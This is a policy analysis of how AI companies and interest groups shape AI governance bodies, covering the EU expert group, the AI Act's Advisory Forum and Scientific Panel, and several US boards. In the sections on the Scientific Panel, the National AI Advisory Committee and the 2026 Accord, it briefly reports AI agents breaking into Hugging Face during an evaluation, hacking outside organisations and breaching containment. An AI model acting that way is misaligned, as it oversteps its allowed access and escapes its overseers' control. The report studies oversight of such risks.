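Public comments contain only what a company is willing to sign and publish. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If those reports are right, even a careful analysis of public comments would miss the more important private discussions.

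Older evidence from pollution policy shows how lopsided that conversation can be. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined ninety rules on toxic air emissions at three stages. Before the agency published a proposal, it had an average of 84 informal communications per rule with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Some imbalance is reasonable, because a regulator needs to know how a factory works before writing a rule for it. But industry had already had many opportunities to shape the draft by the time the public could comment.

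These were not AI rules, and a count of contacts doesn't show what anybody said. Still, the figures suggest that a single meeting of a mixed board before the draft would more than double the average public interest group's contact with the agency, while barely changing industry's.

### How companies talk about AI in public hearings

Researchers can use hearing transcripts to see which ideas witnesses and legislators share. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must stay ahead of foreign rivals. Leach argues that industry witnesses used these ideas to make strong regulation look impossible or un-American, and that senators adopted the same ideas.

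The best example concerns uncertainty about AI's benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. He also said he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some experts had called for one.

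It is harder to show that senators got these ideas from industry. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker, who both compared AI to a genie that nobody can put back in the bottle. But Booker made the comparison at the first hearing and the executive at the third, and both may have picked up a popular phrase. A senator may also believe in AI's benefits because of the evidence for them.

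The number of industry witnesses is uncertain too. Leach counts 21 witnesses in total but elsewhere describes ten of sixteen as industry representatives, so their share is between 48% and 63%. The witness list places Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, both academics, partly in the technology industry. Leach coded the testimony alone and from an openly critical position, so another researcher might have found different themes. Anyone can check the quotations, though, which would be impossible for a closed board meeting.

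### Safety claims as arguments against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies use safety work to influence the law. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid an existing rule and using it to change which rules a government adopts.

Their example of avoidance concerns privacy. In a 2021 submission on the EU's draft AI Act, Google wanted the law to prioritize techniques that let a company train AI without seeing people's data directly. It also argued that these techniques would make it hard to show that the training data met the law's requirements, or to give regulators access to the data. The techniques may well protect privacy, but they would also have made the company harder to inspect.

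The argument about changing the rules centres on evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and how safely it behaves. Several developers promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a specified capability in these tests, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support those promises. Yet in a 2024 letter about a proposed California safety law, Anthropic called the immaturity of evaluation science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge argue that taking both positions favours voluntary standards, because it makes the tests look reliable enough for self-regulation but too unreliable for law.

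The two positions are not strictly contradictory. A test can be good enough to prompt a company's own precautions but too crude to decide who pays a fine. The science of evaluation was young, and a law that fixed one test in 2024 could have become outdated. Yew and Judge also say they are not arguing that the techniques fail to protect people. Their evidence shows that safety claims can serve a company's interests, but the same letter could have come from sincere concern or cynical lobbying.

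A board could try to distinguish sincere objections from lobbying by asking a company what level of reliability would justify a binding rule, then asking again a year later. If the company kept raising that level, its objection would look more like lobbying.

### The case for listening to developers

Without technical knowledge from developers, officials can write rules that don't work. For example, an official might require a hospital to retest an AI model after every change without realising that the developer adjusts it every week. The hospital would then have to stop using the model or ignore the rule. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise.

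Dickinson goes further, arguing that legislators cannot gather all the scattered and fast-changing information that a detailed technology law requires, so they have to guess where the technology is going. This is an argument for relying on general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, not for giving developers more seats.

Another objection is that critics worry too much about the technology industry. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, and many other groups, including lawyers, health care and financial services, will probably put pressure on a central AI regulator because AI threatens their income. Health care and financial services are also critical infrastructure. A hospital association on an AI board might call for strict testing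 because patients could die, because AI competes with its members, or both, so the board should question its evidence as closely as a developer's.

A government can also learn what developers know without giving them seats on an advisory board. It can require them to report test results, call them as witnesses or hire its own engineers. But witnesses choose what to emphasise, and one congressional staffer recalled experts from a cryptocurrency exchange who mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company. Mandatory reports are harder to slant, but someone in government has to understand them.

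### Public comments or a seat on a board?

Public comment and board membership bring in outside evidence in different ways:

| | Public comment on a US rule | Seat on an advisory board |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part? | Anyone | People the government chooses |
| When? | Usually after officials have written a draft | Possibly before a draft exists |
| What must officials do? | Consider the comments before issuing the final rule | Usually nothing |
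| Can participants question each other? | Only in writing, if at all | Yes, if the chair allows it |
| Can outsiders check the evidence? | Generally, because agencies post most comments online | Only if the board publishes it |

Comments are the better channel for detailed evidence that others need to check. Regulators seem to want such evidence. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A board is better for following up a vague answer, and its members may be able to speak while officials are still deciding what the problem is. One of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees thought this early stage might be the most important because it determines what the draft law looks like.

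Early access to drafts makes a board useful to companies as well as to critics. If developers hold most of the seats, they can influence a draft in private and then comment on it in public, while everyone else can only comment in public. A government could reduce this advantage by publishing the evidence that board members submit and inviting replies before the board agrees its advice.

Wagner suggests citizen and scientific panels as a counterweight to information capture. Such a panel could condense thousands of pages into a few disputed points, as long as the company that sent the pages doesn't control the summary. It could also seek out evidence that no one would submit without being asked. For example, a town water department probably won't get a seat on an advisory board, and its staff may not have time to write a comment with ten citations, but they could tell a panel in a short phone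 call which pumps still work when the software fails.

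## Case reports from the European Union

In June 2018, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the group's task as writing ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations. Neither document would be legally binding, but the Commission proposed the AI Act less than three years later, so researchers can compare the group's advice with the law that followed.

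### Writing the ethics guidelines

About half of the group's 52 members came from companies and trade associations. Its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, also sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. Klöver and Fanta point out in *No red lines* that SAP in effect had three voices in the group: the chair, one of its AI experts and the head of the technology trade association Digitaleurope. Counting seats would not show that these three people were connected.

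The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, set out its timetable in his slides *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger 2019). Public consultation on the first draft closed on 1 February 2019, and the group had to deliver the final text by 20 March, after three more meetings. At two of those meetings, members aimed for "consensus in principle" on particular chapters. With so little time, a few determined members could probably get a passage removed by refusing to agree to it.

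### The dispute over red lines

The guidelines were supposed to include "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining them. After several workshops, they proposed limits on research into autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that are not identified as AI.

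Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that many industry members then pushed to delete the term. The published guidelines contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". They refer instead to "concerns", and to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh up and document. The guidelines do, according to Metzinger, allow for cases where no trade-off is ethical, but they leave that judgement to be made case by case.

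Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, was also a member and gave a similar account. She said that Digitaleurope's head, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) agreed with Metzinger's criticism, but he had helped Metzinger write passages that the group left out. Pachl, Metzinger and Haggstrom all wanted a stronger text. Successive drafts showing who requested each change would be better evidence, although researchers usually have less than two members' accounts of the same deletion.

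Academics as well as industry members pushed for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed, and the group reduced it to a footnote. Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped draft the red lines. A member's employer therefore did not reliably indicate their position.

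The same is true of funding. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reported that Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat, received money from technology companies. One of its analysts said Access Now had nevertheless criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* supported the guidelines but called them only a first step.

Metzinger's verdict was mixed. He accused companies and politicians of "ethics washing", which he defined as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. Smuha, who had coordinated the group's work at the Commission, presented them as part of "a continuous journey" towards a suitable governance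 framework. Her description rebuts Metzinger's charge of delay only if binding rules followed the guidelines.

### From advice to binding law

The group published its second document on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over the red lines, shared responsibility for drafting it. ALLAI, whose founders included group members, reported in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* that the document called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. Agence Europe reported in *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* that it also recommended stricter rules for riskier uses.

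Access Now complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the document's overriding aim was to get people using AI as soon as possible. But it praised the scoring ban and the call for specific criteria for red lines. A consumer advocate and an industry lobbyist had overseen a text that was firmer on scoring than the ethics guidelines. It may have helped that few European companies planned to sell scoring systems.

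The Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI disappointed several members of the group. A leaked draft had included a temporary ban on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

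Outright prohibitions arrived in the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposed red lines fared differently:

| Red line proposed in the expert group | Commission's 2021 proposal | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Ban for public authorities | Ban for companies too |
| Automated identification by face | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions | Similar ban with exceptions, plus a ban on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping |
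| AI that hides what it is | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Similar duty |
| Research on autonomous weapons | No ban; military AI is outside the law | No ban; military AI is outside the law |

The group's influence is clearest in the requirements for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes safety software for water, gas and electricity supply. The Commission said it had derived these requirements from the ethics guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness appear in both. Environmental wellbeing, another of the guidelines' seven requirements, became mostly a matter for voluntary codes.

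Other people made many of the decisions. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while she was still a candidate for Commission president. Campaigners and the EU's data protection authorities called for wider bans in 2021. The European Parliament added prohibitions, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, while national governments fought for the exceptions that let police use facial recognition. Those exceptions mainly serve police forces, so they are weak evidence of capture by AI developers.

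In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) analyse the wording of the group's documents and argue that "trustworthy AI" was vague enough for ethicists, lawyers and companies all to support, and that the guidelines quietly put industry's interests first. They also call the guidelines the political forerunner of the EU's later laws. Their analysis suggests that industry could weaken the advice and lawmakers could still find it useful, though a study of wording can't show what officials would have done with different advice.

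Industry members probably did weaken the 2019 guidelines, but the law still included prohibitions. It is harder to tell whether the weakening delayed them. The group suspended work on its policy recommendations in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines, and Klöver and Fanta note that the pause suited industry. The first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines came out. Most of that time was spent drafting and negotiating the law, which would have taken years even if the group had kept its red lines.

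### The Advisory Forum's late start

The AI Act created a permanent place for interest groups in the Advisory Forum. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and members would be unpaid, according to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum*. That is a small matter for a technology company but a real cost for a charity or a town water department. The Forum then took over a year to become fully operational, while work on the AI Act continued:

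| Date | The Forum | Work on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2026 | Not yet appointed | National governments review priorities at the AI Board |
| 29 April 2026 | Civil society groups publish an appeal for its creation | Discussion of amendments is under way |
| 1 June 2026 | Commission appoints the members | Commission also appoints a Scientific Panel |
| 19 June 2026 | First meeting, held online | |
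| 2 August 2026 | Still no co-chairs or rules of procedure | Commission gains enforcement powers over the most capable models |
| 16 November 2026 | Second meeting elects co-chairs and adopts rules | AI Office reports on its enforcement work |

Thirty organisations and five individuals signed the April appeal, which Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* reproduces. They had repeatedly asked the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most capable models, when the Forum would start, and had not received enough information. Meanwhile, they wrote, the AI Office and the AI Board were discussing prohibitions, high-risk classification and fundamental rights mainly with each other. Outsiders with contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how its institutions worked could contribute, but many small groups lacked these.

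The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the duties for high-risk uses such as electricity and water supply from August 2026 to December 2027. ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), an appeal critical of the process, says that discussion of the amendments was limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry. Its signatories acknowledged that the Commission had also held some ad hoc consultations with public interest groups.

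An earlier start might not have changed much, since the Forum gives advice on request and the Commission could have chosen not to ask. But critics and companies would at least have heard each other's arguments, and the Commission would have had to explain why it was bypassing a body created to advise it.

At the November meeting, members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the appeal, as the co-chair representing non-commercial views. The other co-chair, Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI for predictive analytics, represents commercial views. Having two co-chairs makes it harder for either side to control the Forum, though the co-chairs could also block each other.

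The AI Office still chose most of the subject matter. It proposed topics for advice, and members met in small groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. They also discussed the Forum's future work, which gave them a chance to suggest their own topics, such as AI in control rooms.

### Operators and the cybersecurity agency

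The AI Act reserves no Forum seats for infrastructure operators or their regulators. The European Commission said it wanted specialists in "different sectors covered by the AI Act" (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so some ordinary members may be operators, represented by a co-chair who comes from an AI supplier.

The Forum's five permanent members are the EU's fundamental rights agency, its cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and three standards bodies. Under EU cybersecurity law, national authorities send ENISA regular summaries of serious incidents in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health. ENISA can therefore tell the Forum about patterns across many countries that no single operator would see. The European Commission's *Article 67* guarantees ENISA's seat, so the Commission can't remove it for being difficult.

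However, ENISA does not regulate Europe's power companies or waterworks, and the incident data it receives are anonymised and aggregated. The data might show that attacks on water systems are rising, but not that a particular AI tool misread the sensors on an old pump.

### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Scientific Panel consists of 60 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and the European Commission says most of them work in universities. During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule doesn't exclude former employees, who may have useful knowledge of how a company operates. All members must publish a declaration of interests.

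The Panel deals mainly with general-purpose AI models. It can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A model that could disrupt one town's waterworks might not count as a Union-level risk, but one that found a flaw in a controller used across Europe probably would.

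The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. A majority of the Panel must approve it, which means at least 31 votes when all 60 places are filled.
3. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process it, but the clock doesn't start until the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information.
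5. The AI Office either closes the alert or takes action, which can mean demanding documents, evaluating the model or requesting changes. If it acts, three Panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

An alert can therefore lead to serious consequences, including fines and a model's removal from the market, but the Panel can't impose any of them. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the AI Act's preamble, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". The European Commission's *Article 90*, which is binding, is weaker because it provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

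If a third of its members agree, the Panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. If the AI Office refuses, it must explain why, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closes an alert. Only the members assigned to the task may see the documents obtained, so the others might have to vote on an alert without reading the main evidence.

The first serious test of the EU's AI rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU went on to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, although it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

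The Panel held a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information. The companies had to say how often models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports this work without mentioning a formal alert. Contributing questions may be a sensible use of the Panel, since the AI Office was already investigating. It also means that nobody has yet seen how the office handles an unwelcome alert.

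Asking developers questions is useful only if someone can check their answers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) warned that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

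### Should experts and interest groups sit apart?

Separating the Panel from the Forum solves a problem that affected the expert group, because no current employee of an AI developer can vote on whether the Panel should issue an alert about that developer's model. Companies can still put their case through the Forum, where everyone knows whom they represent.

The separation puts operators at a disadvantage. If a hospital on the Forum discovers that a widely used model gives attackers a way into its equipment, it can raise the matter with the Commission, but only the Panel can issue an alert, and the Panel may have no one who has run a hospital network. The regulation partly remedies this by letting the Panel hold a hearing with outside groups if at least three members ask for one and the chair agrees. The Panel must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. Regular hearings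 with operators would give the Panel practical knowledge without giving any company a vote.

Independent experts can also be wrong as a group. In 2019, academics helped remove the section on long-term risks, so excluding industry would not have prevented its removal. According to the remaining footnote, many members considered such risks unrealistic. Seven years later, the Commission was asking developers about losing control of their models. Those incidents did not involve conscious machines or superintelligence, which were also in the footnote, but they make cutting the section look unwise.

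The Panel is less independent of the Commission than of companies. The Commission appoints its members and chooses who works on each task, and the Commission's AI Office helps run its secretariat. Panel members still have more security than members of the US Homeland Security board, because the Commission can dismiss them only for specified reasons, such as breaching the independence or confidentiality rules.

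### The accountability checklist

Applied to the three bodies, the checklist shows how much more the Panel can ask of developers:

| Part | Expert group | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does it examine? | Nobody's; it advised on future policy | Nobody's directly; it advises on how the AI Act works | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Must anyone give it information? | No | No | Developers, if the Commission agrees to demand it |
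| Can members press for more? | Only by persuasion | They can invite outside experts, but can't compel answers | Yes, through hearings and further requests |
| Does it pass judgement? | On types of AI use, not on companies | In opinions, when asked | Yes, by voting on an alert |
| What can follow? | The Commission could use or ignore the advice | The Commission can use or ignore the advice | Investigation, restrictions or fines, if the Commission acts |

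Outsiders can examine all three bodies to some extent. The expert group published its two main documents, and members criticised them in the press. The Forum's annual report could appear long after a decision. The Panel must publish its opinions and recommendations without undue delay, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Those exceptions could cover much of the evidence behind an alert.

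None of the three is responsible for investigating the Commission. If the AI Office closed an alert about a model used in power stations, the Panel's confidentiality rules could prevent members who disagreed from publicly explaining why. The European Parliament could question the Commission about the decision, but only if someone told it about the alert.

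## Case reports from the United States

EU law established the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel, so the Commission can't simply close them. Most American boards on AI and security were created by a president's order or a department head's decision. Two of these American boards lost all their members on the same day in January 2025. The AI Safety and Security Board had published voluntary guidelines for infrastructure, and the Cyber Safety Review Board was still conducting an investigation.

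### The Homeland Security board and its framework

The AI Safety and Security Board first met in early May 2024, less than two weeks after the Department of Homeland Security announced it. It planned to meet every quarter, according to The Record. Because the board did not have to publish minutes, much of what the public knows about the first meeting comes from the board's chair, Secretary Mayorkas. GovCIO's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reported that he told a security conference the day after the meeting that members had described civil rights as "part and parcel of safety". The board's civil rights members may have persuaded him of this, but he may already have agreed, since the Biden administration had earlier published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

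The board's main product, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, came out on 14 November 2024, nine days after the presidential election. The department developed it with the board. It covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI that fails because of poor design or use.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department and the board also ranked risks by scale. An AI tool misjudging the pressure in one town's water mains would be an "asset-level" risk. The same fault in many water utilities would be a sector risk, and it would become a cross-sector risk if hospitals had to close for lack of water. The highest level covers widespread harm to safety or rights, and significant help with building or using weapons.

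The framework makes recommendations to five groups. The table draws on summaries by the law firms Baker McKenzie, Morrison Foerster (2025) and Alston & Bird.

| Group | Examples of what it should do |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, control access, watch for unusual activity, give customers a clear way to report threats |
| AI developers | Test for bias, failures and weaknesses; look for dangerous capabilities; help customers assess risks themselves; support independent assessments of higher-risk models |
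| Infrastructure operators | Buy AI carefully, involve people in important decisions, keep backup systems, test regularly and after incidents, tell the public how they use AI |
| Civil society, including universities and unions | Help write standards, do research, educate the public and policymakers |
| Government | Advance standards through law and regulation, fund safety research, use AI responsibly, respond to emergencies |

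Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that operators should monitor how AI performs in their own plants and tell the developers. Operators might notice problems that developers would otherwise never learn about, such as a model misreading a particular type of old sensor.

Other parts of the framework are easier on developers, who are asked to label AI-generated content only where this is "technically feasible and commercially reasonable". The developer presumably decides what is reasonable. The recommendations fall under five headings, from securing computer systems to monitoring results. None of the headings is about who pays when a model fails, which developers and operators are especially likely to disagree about. Mayorkas said that all 23 members supported the framework. Leaving out the hardest question may have helped secure that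 support, but no public record shows whether anyone raised it.

Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that Mayorkas also said industry had been "intensely engaged" and had helped make the guidelines practical. He told the same briefing that wide adoption might help delay or prevent premature regulation that could "suffocate our inventiveness". He was therefore presenting guidelines that companies had helped write as a possible substitute for binding rules.

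That suggests regulatory capture but doesn't prove it. Mayorkas may have preferred voluntary guidelines before he chose the members, and the framework lists law and regulation among the government's tools. Better evidence would be a draft rule that the department abandoned after hearing from the board, but no such draft is known.

### Did anyone use the framework?

Mayorkas expected the members to follow the framework in their own organisations and encourage others to do the same. But the framework was voluntary, and nobody appears to have published a count of the companies that adopted it, so outsiders can't tell whether Delta or Microsoft did anything differently.

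Even a list of adopters would be hard to interpret. Alston & Bird point out that some of the recommendations, such as vetting suppliers and having an incident plan, were already common in reasonable security programmes. A well-run bank could therefore have adopted them without changing anything. It would be more useful to know how many developers gave operators new test results or allowed an independent assessment they had previously refused.

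The indirect evidence that anyone used the framework is weak. Baker McKenzie advised companies to compare it with their existing procedures, and Morrison Foerster thought that it might become an industry standard, but law firms have an interest in telling clients that new guidance matters. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, still listed the framework in its *Partner AI Publications* in March 2025, after the board's members were gone, but the listing doesn't show that anyone was using it.

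Morrison Foerster contrasts the voluntary framework with the EU's binding AI Act. But in late 2026, American utilities could ignore the framework's guidelines, and most of the AI Act's duties for infrastructure did not yet apply to European utilities because the EU had postponed them.

The board could have asked its members to report publicly after a year on what they had changed, but it lost its members 67 days after publishing the framework.

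### How the Cyber Safety Review Board came to fault Microsoft

The same department hosted the Cyber Safety Review Board, which did examine a named company. President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022. Its members included officials from the FBI and CISA and experts from companies such as Google and the security firm SentinelOne.

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board spent seven months reviewing the breach. Its report, published in April 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

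The board's questions also changed what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023, the company published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained the digital key that let them in. It admitted to the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. The board made Microsoft explain itself, pressed it on a weak answer, and then published its judgement.

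The board couldn't impose a penalty, but others could put pressure on Microsoft over the finding. A House committee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who accepted responsibility for the problems described in the report. By then, Microsoft had linked part of its senior executives' pay to security. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the board, since Microsoft was also dealing with a separate breach by Russian hackers.

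Less than four weeks after the report came out, Mayorkas appointed Microsoft's chief executive to the new AI board. Both boards mixed public and private members, were exempt from FACA, and had no power to force a company to hand over documents, so these features can't explain why only one board criticised a company.

The difference between the two boards' tasks probably matters most. The Cyber Safety Review Board had to investigate a particular breach and publish its findings, while the AI board gave general advice. The investigators also had sources besides Microsoft. The State Department had discovered the intrusion in its own logs, and other cloud companies described how they protected similar keys. This let the investigators check Microsoft's account and compare its practices with those of its competitors. Microsoft also sells a lot of software to the government, which gave it a strong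 reason to cooperate.

An AI board could copy much of this. If a model caused a blackout, the board could collect the grid company's records, ask other developers how they test similar models, and then question the developer responsible. Operators would be valuable even without seats on the board, because their logs would be evidence that the developer does not control.

### Conflicts of interest and missing powers

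Heather Adkins, the review board's deputy chair, was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. She recused herself from the Microsoft review, and Dmitri Alperovitch replaced her as acting deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but left it in 2020. The recusal kept a current employee of a major competitor from judging Microsoft, though it did not entirely remove members' interests from the review.

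Google could still give evidence as a witness, so the board did not lose Google's knowledge. This arrangement was sensible because a competitor's interest in finding fault makes it a useful critic but a poor judge. The same arrangement would have been difficult on the AI board, because a finding about OpenAI would have affected its competitors Anthropic and Google, its partner Microsoft and its supplier Nvidia, all of which had seats. If every member with a commercial interest had withdrawn, few who understood the technology would have remained.

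Biden ordered the review board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered government networks through a software update. But the board reviewed a flaw in other software first and never published a review of SolarWinds. Officials influenced which breaches it examined, so it was less likely to embarrass the government than an independent body would have been.

The board also depended on companies to cooperate. In 2023 the department asked Congress to give the board a limited power to demand information, but Congress did not. A company with fewer government contracts than Microsoft might have declined to answer, and the board could only have noted the refusal in its report.

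### The January 2025 dismissals

On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and ensuring that the department's activities put national security first. He thanked the members and said they were welcome to reapply, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025).

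The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reported a more political reason from a department spokesperson, who said the department would no longer tolerate committees that tried to undermine its security mission, "the President's agenda" or Americans' constitutional rights. The reported passages of the memo don't identify any committee that had wasted money or pushed an improper agenda.

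The Cyber Safety Review Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking group that had entered the networks of at least nine American telecommunications companies. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the dismissals would disrupt the inquiry, according to The Standard's *US DHS fires outside advisers sources say China probe disrupted*. Telecommunications carriers are infrastructure operators, and the inquiry could have required some of them to explain their own security failures. Requiring operators to do this is as important as letting them question developers.

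Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, accused the president of trying to "stack" the review board with loyalists. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, accepted that presidents have a right to their own advisers but objected that the department had removed everyone before it had qualified replacements. He said this would interrupt security work and delay legally required activities.

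Republicans answered that the Biden administration had chosen the review board's members. Mark Green, who chaired the House committee, said that the new leadership should be able to decide the board's future, including whether it was the best way to investigate breaches. Brian Harrell, a former infrastructure protection official, said that most committees are political and that reducing risks quickly "requires ideological synergies". Shared views may make sense for a committee that helps a president carry out a policy, but they are less helpful in investigating a breach, because the facts are the same under any administration.

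In March 2025, DHS abolished eight committees, including the AI board, in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The department said that they had fulfilled their purpose (Friedman, 2025, *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*). One of the eight was the main council for infrastructure operators. The Cyber Safety Review Board was not among the abolished committees listed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, but it had lost the people who did its work.

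Peters attached a list of 35 committees and the authority behind each. Congress had created 20 of them, none of which were among the eight that the department abolished. The authority for both the AI board and the review board came from presidential orders. At a House hearing that week, Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, repeated a proposal to establish the review board in law and make it independent of the department.

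A law would have made the board harder to abolish, but the January memo also removed members from committees that Congress had created. To prevent officials from blocking an investigation by removing the investigators, a law would need to give members fixed terms and limit the reasons for dismissing them, as the EU does for its Scientific Panel.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee by law, and the Commerce Department appointed its first members in April 2022. Miriam Vogel, who led a responsible AI non-profit, was the chair, and James Manyika of Google was the vice chair. The committee was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), so it held public meetings and published its recommendations.

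In its first annual report, in May 2023, the committee urged the government to strengthen its senior AI posts and fill the vacant ones. That October, Biden ordered large agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The Trump administration kept those positions in 2025, although advice in this field rarely survives a change of president. However, many people wanted clearer responsibility for AI inside agencies, so the order might have included these posts without the committee's advice.

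In November 2023, the committee also recommended a system for reporting harmful events involving AI, similar to those for medicines and aviation. The White House announced plans for a reporting system for AI developers almost three years later, after a series of incidents in which models had reached systems outside their tests. The incidents are a more likely cause than the recommendation. Even so, officials sometimes return to advice when an event makes it urgent, and a researcher who checks for results after a year would miss that.

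It is unclear whether the committee is still active. The administration can't repeal the law that established the committee, but it can leave seats empty or seek advice elsewhere. In October 2026, the White House asked the President's science council for advice on AI risk. The council has far fewer members who come from fields other than business than the committee had when it started.

### The Accord of September 2026

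The new arrangement began with company promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should have:

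1. Controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

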